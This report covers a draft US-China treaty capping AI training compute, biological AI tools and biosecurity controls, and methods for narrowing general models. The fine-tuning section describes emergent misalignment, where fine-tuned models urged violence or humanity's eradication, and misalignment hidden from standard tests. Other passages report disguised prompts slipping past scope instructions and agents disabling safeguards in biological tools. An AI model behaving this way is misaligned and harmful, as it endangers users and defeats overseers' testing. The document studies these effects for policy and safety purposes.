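Driving models are harder to classify. One trained from scratch on camera footage and steering records would be about as easy to recognise as a weather model, but Waymo has built driving software from the general model Gemini. If a carmaker asked for an exemption to train a new model of that sort above the cap, its data would rightly include a lot of text, and inspectors would be approving a general model because of the product it was for. They would do better to base exemptions on what the trained model can do, and to test it for abilities a car doesn't need, such as writing software.

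### Responding to violations

Any member could ask another to explain suspicious activity. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer was not good enough, the treaty's Executive Council could order a "challenge inspection", and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours.

The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, where inspections would matter most. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries gather their own intelligence and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

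Sanctions would normally come next. As a last resort, members could take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They could take these actions even against countries that never joined, and other members would agree not to retaliate. The authors cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for using force.

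One weakness of the treaty is how quickly a country could break it. By the authors' figures, a country that expelled its inspectors and kept 100,000 H100s could train a model at 100 times the cap in 12 days. Destroying the world's AI chips and the means to make them might extend that to a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services that run on those chips. The authors prefer to keep the chips. They mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but the draft does not include these switches.

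### How a fixed cap weakens

If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run with compute *C* can achieve what would have taken *C* × *gᵗ* at the start. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that *g* has historically been about 3. At that rate, after three years a run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what initially took 3³ = 27 times as much compute, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than Aguirre's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

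The estimates in *The Closing Window* put the factor anywhere between 3 and 60, which makes a big difference.

| Improvement each year | What a run at the cap equals after three years | Time until a run of 10²² FLOP matches one at the original cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 years |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.1 years |

The last column matters because nobody supervises runs below 10²² FLOP. The limit on hardware weakens in the same way. After three years of tripling, about 0.6 of an H100 would match 16 H100s today, so inspectors would have to monitor individual machines. The authors say that monitoring consumer computers may be impossible and would be wrong in any case. This is their main reason for restricting research, without which the compute limits would last only a few years.

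The inspectorate could also lower the caps. In an emergency, its director could lower them immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep them lower. To offset three years of tripling, the cap would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, and many more weather and driving models would then need exemptions.

The draft has already lost some of its safety margin. Its cap is based on the algorithms and models of August 2025. If efficiency has tripled each year since then, a training run at the cap in December 2026 would achieve what took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, roughly the amount used for DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model.

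### What the 2026 measurements show

Progress may now be faster than the historical trend. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on, in this case text from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

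This doesn't mean that efficiency is improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. A cap would stop that part of the progress, but not the part that comes from better methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

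gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research in a model from around March 2026 and followed it with larger training runs. If so, the steep line partly reflects catching up and may flatten. This would still be a problem for a treaty, because several improvements could arrive together before inspectors had time to lower the cap.

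Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of model capability show no matching break in the trend, which is another reason for caution. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output. Tripling is probably too low an assumption for 2026, but the loss figures are not enough to tell by how much.

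OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using loss to set limits. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each lab would promise not to go past an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a limit would not weaken as pretraining methods improved, because it measures the result of training rather than the compute used. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers or working code.

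### Compute used after pre-training

Developers now get much of their progress from this later stage and from letting models do more work on each answer. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster at about the time both became common. Progress did not speed up on a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, perhaps because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread running since 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) suggests that each lab roughly doubled its pace once, when it scaled up reinforcement learning. On this reading, OpenAI did so in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025.

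The treaty counts reinforcement learning as training, so its training caps cover that but not running a finished model. A site with 100,000 H100s could do about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day, more than eight times the training cap, and this would be legal if the site only ran existing models for permitted purposes.

In 2025 this seemed acceptable to the authors, who did not think existing models could do much to help build superintelligence. By late 2026, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) estimates that AI labour has produced about a twofold speed-up so far, and leaves open whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with a fixed amount of compute. The treaty would fix the compute for training but leave AI systems that are capable researchers running in data centres, so its success may depend on the answer.

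Using AI models for banned research would break the treaty, but inspectors would have to find that research among a huge number of ordinary requests. Scher and colleagues accept that once models can do such research, governments must control how people use them as well as how developers train them, and that this would be more invasive. Aguirre's metering and speed limits would help because they restrict how much work a model can do, and nobody has to read its output to enforce them.

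### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that rivals would refuse or cheat. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, a third country might catch up in a couple of years. They propose encouraging countries to join by letting only members buy AI chips, and using sanctions and then force against anyone who refused to stop.

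This would probably work on most countries, because so few companies can make the chips. It seems less likely to work on a nuclear power, or on China, which has the beginnings of its own chip industry. The paper acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Scher adds that superintelligence differs from a nuclear weapon because it would kill its owner too, so nobody would gain by cheating. This would deter only leaders who believe superintelligence would kill them. Aguirre notes that major powers have rarely been prevented from developing a technology they strongly wanted, so he thinks the United States and China must each decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence. Inspections could then assure each that the other had kept to its decision.

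Another objection is that the inspections are intrusive, because they would put a rival's officials inside data centres that hold medical records, trade secrets and military data. The draft would forbid inspectors to take data away and would allow more automated checks at sensitive sites. It also points out that American nuclear plants already have resident government inspectors. Its answer to the worry that all this would help authoritarian governments is that, without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. That is a good answer only for readers who think superintelligence is close.

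Aguirre thinks chips could report how much computing they do without giving anyone access to data or models. These reports are enough to enforce a cap on computing, but regulators could not use them to allow a weather model while stopping a language model. A treaty that protects privacy better would therefore be less able to allow large narrow systems.

The draft treaty's authors like its research restrictions least. They cite precedents for them, including the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, and the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed not to do some genetic experiments. American courts never settled whether the nuclear rule violates free speech, because the government dropped the case that might have decided it.

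Checking on researchers may also be harder than checking on chips. The authors estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview and follow from job to job. But a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI. Scher calls verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

### Where the United States and China stood in late 2026

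*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which was due to meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

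Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A week later neither government had explained how this would work, and the United States was tightening a ban on Chinese companies (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

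These steps resemble the early stages of the path Scher and colleagues set out, which begins with a joint declaration on unacceptable uses and better communication between officials. Advance notice of large training runs would come next, and then caps. Talks and a pledge about military use are a long way from letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres, particularly while Trump describes AI as a race to win.

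Governments could start some of the technical work without a treaty, such as recording where chips are and making them harder to tamper with. If secure chips take two to five years to develop and efficiency triples each year, a training run at the cap would by then achieve what takes 9 to 243 times as much compute today.

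## Biological models: narrow systems that can be dangerous

The draft treaty would leave nearly all biological models unrestricted because they take little compute to train. That is good for medical research, but some of these models could also help someone design a toxin or make a virus more dangerous. Models like these are the clearest challenge to the idea that narrow AI is safer than general AI.

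### One ability with two uses

Many biological models learn in much the same way as language models. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute in California, learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences from all the main branches of life. It can estimate what a genetic change will do and propose new sequences. Other models design proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body, or small molecules that might work as drugs.

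Evo 2 can do many different tasks in biology, and Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts it in a "general-purpose" category. But it can't write an email or plan a project, so it is much closer to AlphaFold than to a chatbot.

Medicine and misuse often depend on the same predictions. If a model can predict which mutations would help a virus evade immunity, a company can start updating its vaccine before a new strain spreads, but the same information would help someone create that strain.

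Developers can train a chatbot to refuse a request for a weapon, because the request is in words and often reveals what the user wants. Someone using a protein model may enter only a sequence and get another sequence back. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from controls outside the model.

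### The drug-discovery exercise of 2022

The best-known demonstration came from chemistry. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used AI to look for new medicines and avoid molecules likely to be toxic. For a conference run by a Swiss government laboratory, its researchers had the software look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including known nerve agents and new molecules it predicted would be even more toxic. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) described the exercise in *Dual use of artificial intelligence-powered drug discovery* and wrote that they had not previously thought about misuse of their work.

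Nobody made any of the molecules, so the exercise showed only that the software rated them as toxic. Making a nerve agent also takes skill, equipment and government-controlled ingredients. But the exercise is strong evidence against using compute or generality to measure danger, because the company ran narrow software on a server it already owned.

### What current models can do

The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) considered three possible misuses of biological models: designing toxins and other molecules, making an existing pathogen more harmful, and designing a new virus. It found that models were still poor at predicting how easily a pathogen spreads or how it causes disease, which limits the last two misuses. Any design would also need laboratory testing.

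Later in 2025, researchers used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made some of these genomes in the lab, and the resulting viruses infected and killed *E. coli*. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) cites this as a leap in capability. The result weakens the Academies' conclusion about designing viruses, but bacteriophages don't infect people and are much simpler than most viruses that do. The experiment also didn't test whether AI can predict how a disease spreads between people.

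The Global Risk Index that Zakaria describes is the broadest attempt to rate these tools. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 1,131 tools in eight categories and shortlisted 367 that might be among the most capable. They then assessed 57 in depth, scoring what each could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as red (high concern) and 15 as amber (needing individual follow-up). Eight of the 13 red tools were open source.

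The assessors chose the 57 tools because they were advanced, so the share of tools rated red across the whole field is probably well below 13 in 57. The ratings are also expert judgements of a tool's potential. They don't measure how much it would help a real attacker.

Most of these tools are hard to use because a user may have to pick the right one, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret technical output. General-purpose agents can increasingly do this work. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, cites a RAND evaluation in which agents could choose and use several biological tools at a basic level. It also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

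This partly supports the two-track approach. If general agents make narrow tools usable by people without training, restricting the agents would make the tools less dangerous. But it would do little to prevent misuse by trained biologists, who can run the tools without agents.

### How many models have safeguards

Epoch AI searched academic databases for biological models released since September 2024. It used language models to sort about 34,000 papers and identified 1,196 AI models, including some leading chatbots. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard, and 2.5% had a documented pre-release risk assessment.

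Chatbots made up more than half of the models with safeguards. Of the leading language models, 95% had at least one safeguard, compared with 1.4% of the other models (about 17). General models in this field are therefore far more likely to have safeguards than narrow ones, the opposite of what a two-track law would lead people to expect.

Epoch AI's staff checked every entry that reported a safeguard, but the figures may miss precautions that developers took and didn't describe in a paper. Many of the models probably don't need safeguards, since a program that identifies the function of a harmless protein is of little use to an attacker. The rate among the most hazardous tools would be more informative. Epoch AI didn't assess whether the safeguards work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many haven't been thoroughly tested.

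### What governments have done

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for general models and a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Peppin (2025) counts this among the few rules that directly mention biological risk from AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Even that low threshold would have missed most biological models. The models whose training compute Epoch AI could find or estimate used between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ FLOP. The researchers found that a lack of good data limits progress in this field more than a lack of compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse.

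The table applies the tests from the 2023 order and four of the other measures to two imaginary biological models, one near the top of Epoch AI's range and one in the middle.

| Measure | Model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP | Model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order (revoked) | Report to the government | Nothing |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Probably nothing, because it doesn't generate language or images | Probably nothing |
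| Draft treaty | Approval before training | Nothing |
| Aguirre's tiers | Depends on ability, with a higher tier for dangerous knowledge | The same |
| American superintelligence bill | Banned if it gives significant help with weapons | The same |

Only the two measures that consider what a model can do would reach the smaller one, and neither is law.

The United States has not replaced the reporting rule. *AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a hackathon paper from April 2026, mapped 14 American and four British policies and found that most apply after someone has used a model, for example when a lab orders materials. In July 2026 the White House ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that purely computational work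 stays exempt unless it involves an "entity of concern", even if it produces designs for new biological agents. The policy applies once a researcher plans to make such an agent. An interagency group will monitor AI in biology.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains that a design has no practical use until someone makes and evaluates it, which is a good reason to concentrate on the laboratory. But concentrating there may leave the government with no early warning of what the models can do.

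The EU AI Act addresses biological weapons through its duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and it exempts AI built solely for scientific research. Britain has no equivalent law, and its main measure in this area is voluntary guidance from 2024 that DNA suppliers should screen orders. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making such screening compulsory.

### Withholding hazardous data

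Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, from its training data. They did this to make the model bad at working with human viruses, and it did poorly on tests of predicting how changes would affect them. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, removed viral proteins from the training data of the version they released openly, and its performance on virus tests also fell.

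This is direct evidence that withholding data reduces a dangerous ability, but the effect may not last. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training on human viruses improved Evo 2's predictions about them. Anyone who can download a model and obtain the missing data may be able to undo at least part of the protection. Experiments on filtering a language model's training data face a similar problem.

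Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the data itself. They propose five levels, from Level 0, which would cover the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions, to Level 4. Each higher level would cover data that could teach a model more dangerous things about viruses, up to what makes a pandemic virus worse than its natural form. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would send their code to a secure computer and take away only results that had passed a check. They couldn't export a model trained on the most hazardous data.

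The scheme concentrates on new data, since nobody can withdraw data that is already public. Its categories are based on the researchers' expectation that laboratory measurements of what a virus does will matter more than its genetic sequence. The researchers themselves question this assumption, and some models predict a good deal from sequences alone. If larger models do this well, the scheme would have to restrict much more data or provide less protection.

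Withholding data also makes a model less useful to people who develop vaccines and treatments for these viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues would give them supervised access and lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a major outbreak.

### Controlling who can use a model

A developer can instead keep the full model and decide who may use it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, has proposed a framework for this, outlined in *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*. A developer would rate the model's risk, offer different levels of access and check that users are legitimate. A vaccine laboratory could then use capabilities that are withheld from anonymous users.

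There is little direct evidence on how well this works for biological models, partly because few developers have tried it. Only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's database are available only through an online interface the developer controls, while 23% have downloadable weights. Checks on users do little once a model of similar ability is free to download. Agents could weaken these checks further. The Frontier Model Forum expects that agents will increasingly be able to recreate parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software.

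Universities build most biological models, and a small research group has no staff to vet applicants for access from around the world. A strict access rule would therefore favour companies and could shut out scientists at less well-known institutions. The rule is probably best used for a handful of hazardous models, with a government or large institute vetting applicants.

### Screening orders for DNA

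Most laboratories that need custom DNA buy it from a specialised supplier. Screening software compares each order with sequences of concern, such as parts of dangerous viruses, and the supplier checks who the customer is. These checks work whether the customer got the design from a narrow model, a chatbot or a textbook.

Microsoft researchers found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software failed to recognise them, and developers updated the software. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports tests of four of the updated programs. Two reliably recognised redesigned proteins from pieces of DNA only 50 letters long, and upgrades improved the other two. This is the best evidence for any of the three guardrails, because the researchers tested the defence against the threat it was meant to stop. However, the tests don't show how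 well suppliers use the software.

NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype, SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins that a supplier could look for. The mark is meant to help the software, but it would help only with designs from tools that add it.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which will take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 letters or more, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. The policy relies much less than its 2024 predecessor on suppliers vouching for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The National Institute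 of Standards and Technology will verify the screening software and test it with simulated attacks. The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA in the laboratory, which will have to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised.

The main gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy synthetic DNA from any supplier. Suppliers that serve only these customers have little reason to pay for screening (NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have introduced a bill that would cover every supplier selling to American customers (AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*). In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening.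 Such support is unusual for a new regulation, though the AI companies would bear almost none of the cost.

Foreign suppliers are harder to regulate. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that many would adopt American standards to keep their American customers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. The plan would also make it hard for an attacker to find out which suppliers might let an order through.

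DNA screening cannot prevent someone from making a toxic chemical like those in the 2022 exercise, because making one doesn't require DNA. Preventing chemical weapons depends on separate controls on ingredients. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND recommends nine measures against biological attacks, including protecting biological tools and datasets and limiting access to materials.

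### Hazard or a list of exceptions

One conclusion is that the law should regulate AI systems by how much harm they could help someone do, instead of by how general they are. Strict rules would then apply to a small virus model before they applied to a large customer-service bot. Bloomfield and colleagues already take this approach to data. A hazard test would also cover a specialised hacking program, which a law aimed at general AI could miss.

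Measuring the hazard of each model is difficult because there are so many. RAND Europe and its partner assessed 57 tools in depth, while Epoch AI found more than a thousand new models in less than two years. A regulator who had to assess every model before release would either delay a lot of harmless research or assess the models superficially. Hazard is even harder to measure in a general model because it has far more possible uses.

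The other conclusion is to keep the two tracks but make a few exceptions. Biden's order did this by giving biological models their own compute threshold. A better exception would be based on specific abilities, such as predicting how to make a human virus spread more easily, because compute is a poor measure of danger in biology. Developers whose models had no such ability could continue without a licence. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) describes a similar idea from the National Academies, which would tie new controls to the abilities models are shown to have and avoid blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks.

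Exceptions fail if regulators notice a danger too late. Even the company that ran the 2022 exercise had not thought of its software as a risk until then. Zakaria warns that fixed categories go out of date as developers combine biological tools with general AI. RAND plans a public observatory that would keep rating new tools, which would help if regulators can act on the ratings.

For now, the exceptions seem the better choice. Only 13 of the 57 leading tools were red, so a short list could cover the worst of them without requiring licences for the other biological tools. But regulators would have to choose the exceptions by hazard, so a system's generality would determine only its initial classification, which evidence of danger could change. If hazardous narrow models turned up in many more fields, the list would grow until it amounted to a hazard test.

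The case for a short list is also stronger in biology than elsewhere, because a regulator who overlooks a dangerous virus model still has a chance to stop the DNA order. A hacking program's output can do damage as soon as someone runs it, so putting the program on the wrong track would be much harder to correct.

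## Experiments in making a general model narrow

Many products that look narrow now start from a general model. The company in the hiring example fine-tuned an open model to rank applicants, and Waymo trained part of its driving software starting from Gemini. If developers could reduce a general model to one permitted task, regulators could treat the result much like software built from scratch to read mammograms. Otherwise, regulators under a two-track law would have to treat many everyday products as general AI or let general models onto the narrow track.

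Developers have five main ways to try. They are listed here from the shallowest change to the deepest:

- putting instructions and filters around the model, which leaves its weights alone;
- fine-tuning it on the one task;
- training it to lose particular knowledge, which researchers call unlearning;
- cutting parts out of the network (pruning), or training a smaller model to copy it on the one task (distillation);
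- leaving material out of the original training data, so that the model never learns it.

### Instructions and filters

The easiest method is a written instruction, such as telling a chatbot to answer only questions about airline bookings. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on 20 open models, using instructions for 21 different jobs. Each model received questions that belonged to its assigned job and unrelated exam questions, some of which were disguised to look as if they belonged. On average, the models failed to refuse 12% of the undisguised exam questions and 71% of the disguised ones.

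The table shows how four of the models did on questions in English.

| Model | Accepted job questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

Of the models tested, Mistral refused the most off-topic questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate ones, which an airline would probably not accept. Adding a reminder of the instructions improved refusals, by as much as 41% for Llama-3.3.

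These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The off-topic questions were also harmless, so the models had no other reason to refuse them. A model with safety training would probably refuse dangerous questions more often. But the results fit what happened when researchers told medical chatbots to avoid specific directives, and they suggest that an instruction mainly stops users who aren't trying to get around it.

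A filter is a separate program that checks questions or answers and blocks those that don't fit. It adds protection, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) points out that people have found ways past filters too. Instructions and filters also work only while the company runs the model itself, because anyone who downloads the weights gets the general model without either.

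### Fine-tuning on one task

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can restrict the model to its intended task more reliably than instructions can. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), Yunis, Huo and colleagues compared instructions, fine-tuning and other kinds of training on three families of models. They concluded that developers can get a model to answer relevant requests and refuse the rest, and that applying two methods in succession often works better than applying one.

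However, the model's other abilities mostly survive fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of a model's existing abilities. A model fine-tuned to rank job applicants may no longer write poems on request, but it probably still can.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves outside that task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples, including recommending violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call the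 effect emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment by Betley and colleagues. When they fine-tuned on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the flawed code alone can't be the cause. One explanation is that the model infers from the data what sort of author would write such answers, and then writes like that author on every subject.

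Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on these answers and tested them on 44 prompts. Both kinds of wrong answer produced broad misalignment, but correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money fast.

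The team also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* similarly reports that misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero when the researchers blocked a related set of patterns throughout fine-tuning.

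### How common the side effects are

Models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned can give misaligned answers at high rates, even to prompts unrelated to their fine-tuning. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ran 168 such prompts eight times each on models narrowly fine-tuned in medicine, finance or sports. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for medicine, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports.

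The effect also occurs in newer models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four model families tested, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5. But susceptibility varies widely. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after. They scored each change as (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*), where *r* is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and *r′* is the rate after it. A rise from 10% to 40% scores 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.33.

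The average score ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Scores were near zero when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same questions with good answers. The two newest models had the lowest scores, which is encouraging, though Qwen's result may only mean that the fine-tuning method changed less of its unusual architecture. A loss of general competence may partly explain Ministral's high score.

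Some findings suggest that the effect is fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples. It traced this largely to differences in answer length, and once it corrected for length, models could switch repeatedly between aligned and misaligned behavior. This is also a reason to be careful with reported cures, such as the OpenAI team's report that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

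A company that makes a narrow product mostly needs to know whether ordinary training data has side effects. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that fine-tuning on natural, human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The risk to a careful company therefore seems much smaller than the best-known experiments suggest. But *SoK* (2025) found that even harmless fine-tuning data that contained no code made two models write less secure code, though the code worked as well as before. Data with hazardous content increased the number of security flaws by 34%, more than double the effect of harmless data.

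Developers can't reliably avoid the problem by adjusting how they train. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested different learning schedules and found none that improved the model's behaviour elsewhere without making it learn the narrow task less well. Ordinary tests may also miss the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. The models appeared aligned in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the context resembled the coding data.

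An inspector therefore has to test a fine-tuned product on subjects outside its task and in settings that resemble its training data. The amount of fine-tuning is a poor guide to whether these tests are needed. Betley and colleagues needed only a few thousand examples to change a model's behavior outside its task, far below the EU's one-third threshold for modified models.

### Whether unlearning lasts

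Unlearning aims to remove knowledge the model already has. The developer collects a "forget" set of examples on the unwanted subject and a "retain" set on everything worth keeping. In a simple version, further training minimises *L*(retain) − *L*(forget), where *L* is the model's average error on each set. This pushes the model to get worse on the forget set while staying good on the retain set.

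Training a model to unlearn something appears to work well, but a small amount of later training can restore what the model seemed to have lost. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows why tests of a model's answers may not reveal this. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean, so the bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean completely. But when both models were later trained on Korean text, the bilingual one learned it much faster, because the knowledge had stayed in its weights.

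Lee and colleagues found that a new network with random weights, trained to copy the outputs of the unlearned model, acquires the wanted abilities but few of the unwanted ones that unlearning had only hidden. In some tests the new network relearned the unwanted subject almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on it. This method requires training a model again, which takes a lot of compute. A less demanding version damages the unlearned model with random noise and then repairs it by the same copying process. At its strongest setting, this version matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the data.

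Most of these models were tiny, with about 100 million parameters in the language experiment, so the remedy may not work as well on a leading model. A survey of the field, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), concludes that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness, and that the field lacks clear standards for evaluation. Another survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), adds that tests of the model alone can't establish removal if the product also has a memory or outside tools, or if its developer keeps updating it.

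### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

Unlearning removes one subject from a model and leaves the rest, but a regulator who wants a narrow model needs to keep one skill and remove the others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied whether developers could do this, and whether they could avoid having to by training on narrow data from the start.

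The experiments began with an artificial puzzle. Each example was a string of 64 ones and zeros, with four switches in front. Each switch was assigned its own four positions in the string. If only one switch was on, the network had to determine whether its four positions held an odd or an even number of ones. If all four switches were on, the network had to do the same for all 16 positions together.

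The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four small tasks and the combined task. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, and most of the 27 needed no more than 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

This is probably because the small tasks served as stepping stones. A network can compute the four small answers in its first layer and combine them in its second. Without the small tasks, it has to find the right 16 positions all at once. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 5 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 16.

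If real skills build on one another in this way, some narrow systems may need broad training. A model that reviews contracts might first have to learn a good deal about ordinary language and business. But Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. AlphaFold is another narrow system that didn't need broad training. The experiment shows that a narrow system can need broad training, but not which useful products do.

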